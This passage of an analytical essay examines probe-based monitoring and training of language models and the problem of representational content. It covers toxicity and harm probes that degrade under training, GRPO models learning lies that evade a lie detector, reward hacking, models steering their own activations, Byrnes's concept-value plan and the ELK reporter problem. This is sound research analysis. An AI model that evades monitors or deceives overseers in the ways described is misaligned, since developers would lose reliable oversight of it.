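where g(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe computes from the activations. The probe's weights stayed fixed, but the activations came from the model under training, so the reader was live.

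Before training, 22 or 23 per cent of the model's responses were toxic. The last three columns below show the AUC after training for probes used in training, probes held out from training, and new probes fitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
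| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO with a probe reduced toxicity by more than a third and left the probes accurate. The SFT penalty hardly affected toxicity. Each result comes from a single run evaluated on 100 prompts, so the 3-point difference in SFT is only three responses, less than half its standard error. The 9-point fall in DPO with one probe is about 1.6 standard errors.

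Wehner and Fritz were surprised that the probes remained more effective after DPO when a probe had ranked the pairs than when the classifier had. They suggest that the model keeps the features the probe uses because they help it tell the pairs apart. In both cases, however, the model was shown only which response was preferred, never the probe or the classifier. The refitted probe's AUC of 0.770 is also oddly low, because refitting could always have reproduced a held-out probe, which scored 0.866. The refit probably had too few toxic examples. With 100 responses, 11 of them toxic, an AUC near 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the whole comparison needs to be repeated with more data and several seeds.

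### Why the penalty changed so little

The SFT penalty applied to fixed comments from the dataset rather than to text the model generated. Training could therefore reduce the penalty only by changing how the model represented those comments, so any effect on the model's own responses had to be a side effect.

Training can also lower the score very easily by shifting every activation by −c · w/(w · w), which reduces the probe's sum w · h + b by c for every text. Toxic texts still score higher than harmless ones, so the AUC doesn't change, and the behaviour need not change either if the shift doesn't affect later layers or they compensate for it. Wehner and Fritz think that something like this happened, since the scores fell but mostly kept their order. Raising λ from 1 to 1,000 and combining ten probes in three different ways did not help much. Final toxicity ranged from 32 to 42 per cent,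 compared with 40 per cent without a penalty in that experiment.

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, also passed the training signal through the probe into the activations, but applied it to the model's own answers. They started with two chat models that complied with harmful requests. When they kept the probe's weights fixed, harmfulness levelled off at a high level, even though the activations had crossed to the side the probe classified as harmless. When they kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmfulness fell substantially. A similar procedure made a third model more honest.

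The trained models rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them instead. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". On a functional-role account, one would expect this if later layers use the altered state to determine what the request is about. This evidence is only suggestive, because training could instead have taught the model a habit of giving harmless answers.

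This was one of the settings in which Fel and colleagues degraded the original probe by passing the training signal through it. Its AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not they kept refitting the probe used in training. When they used the same probe's score as a plain reward, the AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. They also added a direct penalty on the policy's activations to a method that scored outputs with a frozen copy. This change alone lowered the original probe's AUC from 0.82 to 0.67 in one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 in the other. Each run used only one seed, but the results all suggest that the direct route through the activations was the main cause. Wong and colleagues' coding task showed that a plain reward can also do harm.

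A frozen copy does not guarantee good behaviour either. When Fel and colleagues trained for longer with one, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness but were useless.

### What a refitted probe shows

After SFT with one probe, the training probe's AUC was 0.942 and a refitted probe's was 0.973. Refitting recovered much more in Fel and colleagues' experiment, after 400 updates with the training signal passing through the probe. The original probe then tended to rank harmful answers below harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.30, but refitted linear probes reached at least 0.83, so the information was still there.

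This counts against identifying a concept with one direction in the activations. If the direction carried the content, the model would have lost the concept of harm when the old probe failed, but another linear probe could still find it. A direction can also rotate without making the old probe fail. In one of Tsatsos's runs with a frozen copy, the direction between the average harmless and harmful answers rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe kept an AUC of 0.84. A correlational theorist can accept all this by assigning content to a pattern of activity that different directions can pick out.

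The average cosine between the directions of the ten toxicity probes was only 0.25, which seems to support the same conclusion but could be mostly estimation error. If each probe's direction is a shared direction plus independent noise, the cosine between two probes is the square of the cosine between each probe and the shared direction. Each probe would then have a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction, or an angle of 60 degrees, and averaging ten probes would reduce the angle to about 29 degrees. That may help explain why held-out AUC after DPO was 0.994 with ten probes and 0.938 with one. The extra probes did not reduce toxicity further, and Wehner and Fritz consider them largely unnecessary when developers can refit probes.

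Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring by how much of the original probe has to change. A developer can reuse the probe, refit a linear one, fit a non-linear one at the same layer, look at another layer, or use a separate model to judge the inputs or outputs. Their experiments with bird photographs show that a model can still contain information that a refitted linear probe fails to detect. In the training photographs, land birds always appeared against land and water birds against water. After the researchers applied a method for removing linear information about the background, a refitted linear probe had an AUC of only 0.59, but a non-linear one exceeded 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

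A successful refit doesn't show that the model uses the information. In the same bird task, Fel and colleagues penalised the classifier's sensitivity to the background instead of trying to erase information about it. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 51.6 per cent to at least 93 per cent. With some of these penalties, the classifier largely stopped relying on the background, even though the original probe could still identify it almost perfectly.

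Refitting is an especially weak test of use for toxicity, because almost any competent language model will encode whether the text it is processing is abusive, and the probes take activations averaged over a response the model has already written. Wehner and Fritz therefore say they can't determine whether DPO removed toxic reasoning or left it in place while making the outputs less toxic. Only an intervention of the kind Harding describes could settle this.

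A small experiment in July 2026 found a similar limit in using probes to detect reward hacking. A half-billion-parameter model learned arithmetic from an automatic checker whose planted bug made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt displayed that wrong result as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time. A linear probe detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint classified every case correctly. Before the model began its answer, the probe did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.565, so it gave no useful early warning. When the checker also required written steps, the model learned to do the sums and never learned to disguise the copying. The experiment used one tiny model on one artificial task, with single runs, and did not train the model against the probe. It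 suggests that probes add little where a simple check of the output exists, but it is weaker evidence about cases where none does.

### Paying a model for lies that escape

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a setting in which the incentive to deceive remains. They imagined cheap human labellers, who prefer a lie they don't notice, and expensive ones, who check the facts. A lie detector flags suspicious answers for the expensive labellers. The researchers simulated both kinds of labeller with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie.

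The dataset contains about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it. The detector, a linear probe on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was fitted to 5 per cent of the data.

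The researchers converted the rewards into preferences with a standard formula, in which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is e^a/(e^a + e^b), where a and b are the answers' rewards. By this formula, an undetected lie beats the truth 73 per cent of the time and a detected lie should beat it 12 per cent, although the paper gives 5 per cent for detected lies. The detector affected only these preference labels, and the reward never used the trained model's activations.

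They then compared two training methods. DPO trained the model on the prepared pairs, which other language models had written. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, had the model write several answers to each question and made the better-scoring ones more likely. A reward model trained on the same preferences scored the answers.

With GRPO, how often the model lied depended strongly on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. A model trained with a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies lied in 8 per cent of its answers. With a detector that caught 57 per cent, the model lied in 93 per cent of its answers, almost always without triggering the detector. The change happened abruptly at a true positive rate of about 70 per cent. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates.

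The weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model also affected GRPO. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, models trained with penalty weights below 0.05 told undetected lies about 90 per cent of the time, while heavier weights reduced deception towards zero. At a weight of 0.001, every answer followed the same cautious template, much like the Countdown model's. The weight mattered much less when the detector caught about 90 per cent of lies. For DPO, the weight made no clear difference.

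Even with the deceptive GRPO model, the detector's score partly separated lies from truthful answers. The model's lies scored below the detection threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught those, though with more false alarms.

### When changing the behaviour is the cheapest response

These methods identify an internal state by its correlation with labels for toxicity, harm or lying. They also rely on the assumption, seldom stated by their designers, that the easiest way for training to improve the probe's reading is to improve the model's behaviour. Which way is easiest depends on the method. When the training signal passes through the probe, small weight changes are easiest, and shifting the activations usually takes a smaller change than learning new behaviour. When training only selects among outputs, it is easiest to reinforce whatever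 the model already produces fairly often.

The toxicity study met this assumption in DPO because the least toxic of five ordinary responses was usually a real improvement, and the probe scored responses only once, before training, so training could not search for new kinds of response that the probe would score wrongly. In SFT, the assumption failed because the penalty could not reward better responses. Libon and colleagues partly restored it by continuously refitting the probe, which removed the benefit of moving away from one fixed boundary.

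Cundy and Gleave's rewards allow a more exact calculation. If a detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without knowing which lies will escape earns on average

−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t.

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so lying without knowing which lies will escape detection gets a higher average reward only if t is below one third. At t = 0.57, the average would be 0.29. The GRPO model still lied almost all the time, which makes sense only because it had learned which lies escape detection. The DPO model had much less opportunity to learn this, because it never tried out its own answers and saw only one pair of answers for each question.

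Even an accurate detector offers limited protection once a model can tell which lies it misses. Suppose the starting model lies in 5 per cent of answers and the detector catches 90 per cent of those lies. Undetected lies then make up 0.5 per cent of answers, and truthful answers 95 per cent. Under the rule given earlier for balancing reward against a KL penalty of weight β, training multiplies the ratio of undetected lies to truthful answers by e^(1/β). At Cundy and Gleave's usual weight of 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, and the best policy would lie in 99 per cent of its answers. The weight would have to be at least about 0.19 for most answers to be truthful.

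Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models stayed honest under similar conditions, apparently because the reward model had too few examples of undetected lies to learn what distinguished them. When they gave a reward model direct access to the assigned rewards, deception persisted up to a detection rate of about 75 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for the usual reward model. They expect larger models to learn such distinctions from fewer examples, although larger models also make better detectors possible. Their tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

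They recommend using detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, preferring prepared answers for training, strongly penalising departures from an honest model, and keeping a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. The evidence comes from one artificial dataset and a starting model that already had some training in honesty, so the exact thresholds may not apply to other datasets or models.

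## Giving value to a concept's activation in a model-based agent

The methods described so far use a readout to train a model or to select among its outputs. In 2023, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn much as a brain does, proposed building the readout into how an agent chooses plans instead. Developers would find the internal activity that accompanies a concept such as "human flourishing" and make the agent value any thought that contains the concept. Byrnes calls this his "plan for mediocre alignment" and returns to it in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He offered it as something to try if developers urgently needed a plan, and did not claim that it would succeed. Nobody has yet built such an agent, so the evidence consists of arguments and of experiments on language models.

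### The parts of the agent

Byrnes assumes model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict its surroundings and uses the predictions to plan. The agent's world model learns from sensory input and produces thoughts, which here include memories, imagined scenes and plans. A separate critic assigns each thought a value, a number for how good or bad it seems. A planner searches for thoughts with high values and carries out the plans among them. Byrnes roughly compares the world model to the brain's cortex and the critic to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain.

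The world model and the critic learn separately. If the agent learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, its world model changes but its values do not. If it tries a new activity and receives a high reward, the critic raises the value it assigns to that activity. Byrnes expects the critic to use something like temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of each thought towards the reward and value of whatever follows it.

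In Byrnes's simplified model, the value of a thought combines the values of the concepts in it. If aᵢ(x) is how strongly concept i is active in thought x, and vᵢ is that concept's value, then

V(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) · vᵢ.

The thought of a moon poster on a wall gets some of its value from "moon" and some from "poster". Byrnes imagines someone who comes to adore the moon because a person they idolise praises it. The value of "moon" rises, and so does the value of gazing at the moon, training for a lunar mission and collecting moon-themed trading cards.

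The plan needs a critic that developers can find and edit. Byrnes expects the source code to keep the critic separate from the world model. John Wentworth, who proposed pointing a model's internal search at one of its concepts, instead expects beliefs and desires to share one learned structure. Language models may already contain something like a critic. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to estimate a model's chance of answering correctly, then identified the 1 per cent of units in a layer that the probe relied on most. Setting these units to zero in one layer at a time cut accuracy on maths problems from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent, averaged over four layers. Zeroing the same number of random units left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. They also tested factual recall in one layer, where accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test and fell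 by 3.0 on another.

The units therefore seem to matter for reasoning, but deleting them can't test whether they act as a critic. Raising a critic's estimate for a line of reasoning should make the model more inclined to pursue that line. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, partly because the units they chose may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

### Locating the concept and raising its value

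Byrnes suggests finding the concept by playing videos to the agent and recording which activity occurs when someone says "human flourishing". People could also label scenes of flourishing second by second, and developers could fit a predictor to the labels. *we have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, an essay that endorses the plan, describes evoking the representations in the agent and then connecting them to the critic. All these methods locate the concept by finding activity that correlates with a phrase, an example or a request.

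The disjunction problem applies here because the activity might stand for flourishing, for a person saying "human flourishing", or for a person saying it in a video. Byrnes accepts that this could go wrong. Before editing any values, he would study when the activity occurs and what it connects to. This would add evidence about the activity's role to the original correlation. The agent would also have to treat videos as videos rather than as real events, and he thinks this might require some training in a robot body.

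The same difficulty is one reason he prefers "human flourishing" to a target such as "I am being helpful". To find the activity for that thought, developers would have to identify a moment when the agent was sincerely helpful, but it might behave the same way if it were only pretending. He also wants a concept that matches recognisable situations, because an agent can't easily judge how well a plan fits an abstract philosophical ideal.

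Next, developers set the value of the concept very high and the values of all others to zero. With F for flourishing, the formula becomes

V(x) = v_F · a_F(x),

so the agent ranks its thoughts by how strongly each one activates the concept. In practice, Byrnes expects it to need some other values too, or it might neglect to charge its battery. He would let the old values fade gradually while the critic learned new ones for useful steps. He would also alter the critic's learning so that the value of flourishing could never fade and no other value could come close to it. The timing matters as well, since the agent must understand flourishing before the edit but must not yet be able to resist it.

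Byrnes doesn't frame the plan in terms of a theory of content, but its later steps depend on functional role. Once the value is in place, a correlation between the activity and a spoken phrase is of little use. The activity has to rise when the agent predicts that a plan would make people flourish, and stay low when it predicts that the plan would not. The reader changes over time because the activation comes from a world model that keeps learning. Optimization pressure comes from the planner, which can compare many thoughts without changing the agent's weights.

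### Thinking of flourishing and expecting it

A concept can be active in a thought for many reasons. Chalmers distinguishes concepts from propositions, which can be true or false, and propositions from the attitudes a system takes to them. "Flourishing" is a concept, while "the townspeople are flourishing" is a proposition that an agent might believe, want or merely suppose. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in "Kill humans" and in "Don't kill humans". Attitudes matter even in a system as simple as a thermostat, which can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it should be 70.

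In an invented example, an agent in a small town has four thoughts:

| Thought | Attitude | Activation of "flourishing" |
|---|---|---|
| If I help to open a clinic, the townspeople will flourish | Prediction | 0.6 |
| The townspeople are not flourishing | Belief | 0.6 |
| Suppose the townspeople were flourishing | Supposition | 0.6 |
| I could spend the day reading essays on human flourishing | Possible plan | 0.9 |

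An agent that values only the activation has no reason to prefer the first thought to the second or third, and it likes the fourth best. A standard decision rule avoids this by giving value to a proposition and keeping the probability of that proposition separate:

expected value of a plan = P(F | plan) · U(F) + P(not F | plan) · U(not F).

Here F is the proposition that the townspeople flourish, and U is how desirable an outcome is. Suppose U is 1 if F is true and 0 if it is false. If the clinic gives an 80 per cent chance of F and the essays give 10 per cent, the clinic is worth 0.8 and the essays 0.1. The activation reverses this order because it measures how strongly a thought relates to flourishing, not how likely the plan is to bring flourishing about.

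In Byrnes's model, perception and belief provide a partial defence by constraining the agent's thoughts, so it can't just decide to expect that a useless plan will make everyone flourish. If the world model predicts that a plan will fail, the imagined outcome should activate the concept less. But the essay plan involves no false prediction, since the agent would read about flourishing, as it expects to. The moon-lover's trading cards raise the same problem, and Byrnes treats their appeal as a normal consequence of valuing the moon.

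He also acknowledges that giving value to a concept is odd, because it makes sense to call an action or a state of the world good, but not to call the moon good in itself. He replies that people do this all the time, that the brain's learning algorithms make it possible, and that future AI systems may work the same way. His reply makes the plan more plausible as a description of human motivation, but people who love the moon also have many other values that keep this one from dominating their lives.

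A more precise method would give value only to the agent's predictions that people will flourish. It would have to identify the concept, the people it applies to and the agent's attitude, which here is prediction. Chalmers describes early work on identifying what a concept applies to, in which Jiahai Feng and colleagues used probes to match names with countries and so recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". These probes suit belief-like states, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals without independent evidence of what a system's goals are.

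### Loss and self-deception

Byrnes does explain why a moon-lover would hate the idea of a villain blowing up the moon, even though the thought contains the moon. He suggests that it has two steps, with the moon present in the first and absent in the second, and that the critic responds to the change. He leaves the details open. In the simplest version, a plan made up of thoughts x₀, x₁, …, xₙ gets the sum of the changes in value from each thought to the next, which is

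Σ [V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)] = V(xₙ) − V(x₀).

If the moon's presence is worth 1 and its absence 0, destroying it scores −1. Endangering the moon and then rescuing it scores 0, so the agent gains nothing by creating threats for itself to avert.

This works only if the concept becomes inactive when the agent thinks of the moon as gone. That might happen if thoughts resemble pictures, because a picture of a moonless sky has no moon in it. But the sentences "there is a moon" and "there is no moon" both contain the concept. An agent whose thoughts were more like sentences would need some other way to represent absence, and the critic would have to account for it. Even with picture-like thoughts, a plan that ends with reading about flourishing still scores well, because the rule compares a plan's last thought with its first.

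Byrnes also considers whether the agent might alter itself to believe falsely that people are flourishing. He argues that it wouldn't, because it would judge that plan by its present values. Someone who loves the moon won't arrange to be convinced that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon, since they can foresee that this would do nothing for the real moon. The argument applies to the agent only if its critic responds to the predicted state of the world rather than to the agent's predicted belief about it. The thought "I will believe that everyone is flourishing" also contains the concept of flourishing. If that is enough for the critic to give the thought a high value, the agent will be attracted to self-deception even though it knows the belief would be false.

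A commenter on the plan objected that people fail in this way all the time. Someone who can't tell the moon from the paper circle will protect the paper, and will judge any proposed correction by the same mistaken value. Byrnes treats this as a separate failure, in which developers gave value to the wrong concept. The distinction is fair, but an agent that protects its present values would then also protect the developers' mistake.

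### Can language models change a representation by thinking?

An agent that values a concept's activation might raise it just by thinking, without helping anyone. Some experiments have tested whether language models can do something similar. In 2025, Jack Lindsey found that telling a model to think about a certain word while writing an unrelated sentence changed how strongly its activations aligned with that word, according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026). Li Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences labelled by a probe, for example as morally good or bad, then told them to imitate one of the labels. The probe's output moved in the requested direction.

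Aoki and colleagues question how much that second result shows. A model can infer from the examples what the probe measures, then raise a morality score by writing a kind sentence, without special access to its own activations. In another version, Ji-An and colleagues replaced the model's output with a fixed sentence, but the activations could still reflect the sentence the model had been about to write.

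To rule this out, Aoki and colleagues adapted a method from human neuroscience, in which volunteers watch a circle grow or shrink with their brain activity and learn to enlarge it without being told how. They asked a language model to maximise a score while repeating only a given sentence. After each repetition, a probe read the model's activations, averaged over the sentence, and the model received a score from 0 to 100. In some sessions the score rose with the probe's output, in others it fell as the output rose, and in the rest it was random. Each session lasted 50 turns. After every turn, the researchers also asked the model to classify the sentence, but kept its answer out of the conversation.

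They tested four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, at five depths in each. Each probe measured positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth, and the probes' average accuracy was 73.1 per cent. The models repeated the sentence correctly 93.7 per cent of the time. For each model, depth and type of probe, the researchers compared the two opposite scoring rules at the final turn twice, once by the probe's output and once by the model's own classification, for a total of 120 tests.

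| | Tests with a significant effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|
| All tests | 45 of 120 |
| Sentiment | 24 of 40 |
| Moral acceptability | 13 of 40 |
| Truth | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B, all three probes | 19 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, all three probes | 6 of 30 |

Every effect was small, with a standardised size below 0.5. If the probe's outputs are roughly normally distributed, an effect size of 0.5 means a session rewarded for a high output ends above one rewarded for a low output about 64 per cent of the time. In the sentiment experiments at the middle layer, the output rose under all three scoring rules, so much of the change was unrelated to the feedback.

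Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not reliably control their representations. They corrected for the number of tests, so the 45 significant results are unlikely to be pure chance, but something other than control could explain them. Under the first rule, a sentence that the probe already rates as positive earns high scores, and under the opposite rule it earns low ones. If high numbers in a conversation make the model's activations look more positive, the two conditions would differ even if the model never tried to control them. For sentences rated as negative, the difference would be reversed. Showing the model scores copied from a different session would help test this explanation.

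The study is mildly reassuring for developers who use hidden probes to monitor a model, although Aoki and colleagues note that failing this task doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. It is less reassuring about Byrnes's plan. The models had to work out from a number which internal feature was being scored, but his agent wouldn't need to, because its critic would respond directly to the concept and its planner would already be searching for thoughts with high values. Lindsey's experiment, in which the model was told which word to think about, is a closer comparison.

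### When the concept changes

The plan assumes that the concept will still stand for flourishing after years of learning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls changes in the concept the major danger of giving an agent a fixed desire. A concept such as flourishing is a loose bundle of associations, which shift as the agent learns and as the world changes. Stopping the world model from learning would prevent some of these shifts, but he thinks an agent that couldn't keep learning would accomplish little of importance.

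The effect on the value depends on how the concept changes. If the same units come to respond to different things, the value stays with the old pattern, whose content has shifted. For example, the agent might come to associate flourishing mainly with measured happiness and pursue that. If the agent instead replaces the concept with several more precise ones, the new concepts start with no value, so the agent could understand human welfare better than before and be indifferent to it. The old pattern would keep its high value but would rarely be active in the agent's predictions, much like a probe direction whose role other directions have taken over.

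The critic's ordinary learning might pass some value on to the new concepts, but Byrnes's safeguard against rival desires would keep their value well below the old one's, even if they were better successors to it. Developers could make an exception, but they would first have to decide which new concept was the right successor to "human flourishing", and the original videos and labels may fit several equally well.

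A historical theorist might expect prediction to keep the concept stable. The concept stays in the world model because it helps to predict what people do and say, including when they use the word "flourishing", and this should discourage drift in familiar situations. Prediction constrains the concept much less in situations that nobody has yet discussed. The developers' edit adds no further constraint, because it changes the concept's value and not what the concept is selected to track.

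Byrnes warns that people are likely to underestimate this problem. "Human flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good", so when people ask whether a strange new way of life counts as flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions, and the concept seems to extend naturally to the new case. The agent has only a learned pattern, which may match our concept on every familiar example but doesn't draw on human moral feelings to judge unfamiliar cases. When a plan fits some associations of the concept but not others, Byrnes thinks the agent might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

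One objection is that language models already give sensible answers about whether odd science-fiction scenarios would be examples of flourishing. Byrnes replies that these scenarios are not new to the models, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. A commenter on his essay argued that models such as Claude Opus can reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions learned from human writing and later training. The commenter added that much of human morality also comes from culture rather than instinct. If so, an agent could have some of the resources that Byrnes thinks it would lack. The plan would still need those resources to influence what the agent values, and giving a fixed value to one concept does not make that happen.

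Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023. In *My AGI safety research*, a review he wrote at the end of 2025, he objects that it conflicts with continuous learning, though he remains confused about how serious this problem is. His other objection is that it would create a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. He also works on an alternative that would give an agent motives modelled on human social instincts. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) discusses several ways that could fail too, such as the agent caring about the wrong set of beings.

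## Reporters trained to state what a model knows

An agent that values a concept's activation can't tell a thought that people are flourishing from a thought that they are not. A reporter is a model, or an extra part of one, that receives another model's activations and a question in ordinary language, and returns an answer. It avoids this problem by working with whole statements. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a reporter that answers honestly even when nobody can check its answers. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, mostly explains why the obvious methods could fail.

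### A diamond and a camera

Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has a camera and many machines that can stop thieves, but the machines are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs them. The system is built around a predictor, a network that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted footage would get the best rating.

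Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a replica or hang a picture of it in front of the lens, and the predicted footage would still look perfect. But if the predictor gets the footage right because a picture will be hanging there, its activations must somewhere represent that fact. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge.

To get at what the predictor knows, developers would add a reporter to it. The two would share all the computation that works out what will happen, then the predictor would produce footage and the reporter would answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to answer with confidence, such as those where a weak AI system runs the vault and its attempts at tampering are obvious. They would hope that the reporter also answers honestly about plans that nobody can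 follow.

### Two reporters with one set of training answers

Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The people's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have no such variable and instead record what occupies each point in space. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among those points and sets the people's variable accordingly. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and calculates what a person would conclude from them.

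| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, footage normal | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, theft visible | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, footage normal | No | Yes |

The training cases come from the first two rows, where the reporters agree. Adding cases from the third row would make the training favour the human simulator, because people would label those cases "yes".

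This is a hard case for correlational content. On the reference distribution, both reporters' answers correlate perfectly with the truth and with what people believe, so the correlations don't determine which one the answers are about. This is the disjunction problem without even a rare error, like the cow at night, as evidence of the difference. The bound given earlier for the exam example doesn't help either. With r = 1, the readout has no error on the reference distribution, but the bound applies only if that distribution gives every new situation some probability. It gives undetectable theft none, so the divergence D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

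The reporter's training history doesn't settle the matter either, since the same labels would have rewarded both reporters. If anything, it favors the wrong reporter, the one that simulates a person. Christiano and colleagues point out that people produced the labels by looking at the footage, so simulating a person is in a sense the correct way to reproduce the labels.

They decline to define knowledge formally, but they list informal signs of it. One is that the predictor's computation contains a feature that robustly correlates with the fact in question, and that this correlation is causally responsible for the predictor's low training loss. This is close to Dretske's later, function-based view, with training in place of natural selection, though they don't make the comparison themselves. It gives a good reason to say that some state of the predictor represents the diamond, but it doesn't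 establish what the reporter's "yes" represents. The whole difficulty is in connecting the two. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### The answers as a reward

The simplest use of a reporter is to reject any plan for which it answers "no". Christiano and colleagues also hope to turn its answers into a reward for reinforcement learning or for a search over plans. The reporter would only have to answer plain questions, such as whether someone is alive and has eaten, and whether the camera shows what is really there. People would use the answers to judge how the next day would go under each plan, and to choose which future version of themselves, or which other person, they would trust to make the next judgement. That delegate would choose another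 in the same way, and so on, with every step depending on honest answers from the reporter. The AI would act as the last delegate in the chain would prefer, which leaves hard questions about what is good to people who have had longer to think.

In an invented example, the vault's planner compares two plans.

| Plan | Chance that the diamond stays | Chance that the footage shows it |
|---|---|---|
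| Lock the inner doors | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hang a picture in front of the lens | 0.50 | 0.99 |

If the reward is the probability that the reporter answers "yes", the direct translator gives the doors 0.90 and the picture 0.50. The human simulator gives them 0.90 and 0.99, so the planner hangs the picture. A plan certain to protect the diamond would beat both, so the human simulator doesn't favour deception as such. It gives deception the higher reward whenever deceiving is easier than protecting the diamond, which is likely when the thieves are skilled.

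The more plans a planner searches, the more likely it is to find one that fools people. Suppose that one plan in a million would do so. A search over n random plans finds at least one such plan with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which is 0.1 per cent for a thousand plans, 63 per cent for a million and over 99.99 per cent for ten million. A developer who checks a thousand plans will therefore almost certainly see the two reporters agree. A powerful planner will find the plans on which they differ and, if a human simulator supplies the reward, rank those plans highest. Optimization is therefore predicted to move the system towards situations in which people would be wrong.

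### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a kind of game. One player proposes a method, and the other describes a possible world in which it produces a bad reporter. They consider a method beaten if any such world exists, however unusual, because they want methods that will still work on systems far more capable than today's.

Several proposals aim for labels that a human simulator would get wrong. A trusted person could run the vault, try to fool the other observers and then label the results, knowing what happened. A reporter could still match these labels by simulating an ideal observer who thinks of every trick a person could. Developers could extend human understanding with AI assistants, but the predictor might learn facts in training that even people with assistants would need far more computation to discover. In the most ambitious version, people would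 adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best. That model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, and people could then no longer label anything.

### Penalties on the reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, the training needs another way to do so, such as a penalty added to the reporter's loss. Both reporters have the same error on the labelled questions, so training should then favor the one with the smaller penalty.

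One candidate is a penalty on complexity, since the direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of variables, whereas the human simulator needs a full model of how people reason. However, the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of people does not. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Their imagined predictor tracks every cell, while the people in that world see only counts of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, which takes little more space when the patterns get bigger. Once the patterns are big enough, the penalty favours the simulator. The proposal doesn't appeal to any account of content,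 and depends on the right interpretation also being the shortest.

Penalising computation time comes a little closer to functional role. To answer a question, the human simulator has to reason from the footage to its causes, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The translator has this advantage because the predictor already uses some state to keep track of the diamond. The counterexample again depends on the predictor's size. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, looking things up may itself be slow, while simulating a person takes no longer than before. Very hard reasoning problems in the training data would slow the simulator down, but some of them, such as breaking a code, would defeat the translator too. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the others and think that a clever choice of data might overcome it.

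The clearest appeal to functional role is a penalty based on which part of the predictor's computation the reporter reads. The predictor computes the footage last, after it has computed where the diamond is. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads, plus any it does itself. Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen tears an hour later. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will tear, because a person's answer depends on it. In effect, the penalty identifies the state that represents the diamond by its causal role, which is to help produce the expected footage rather than result from it.

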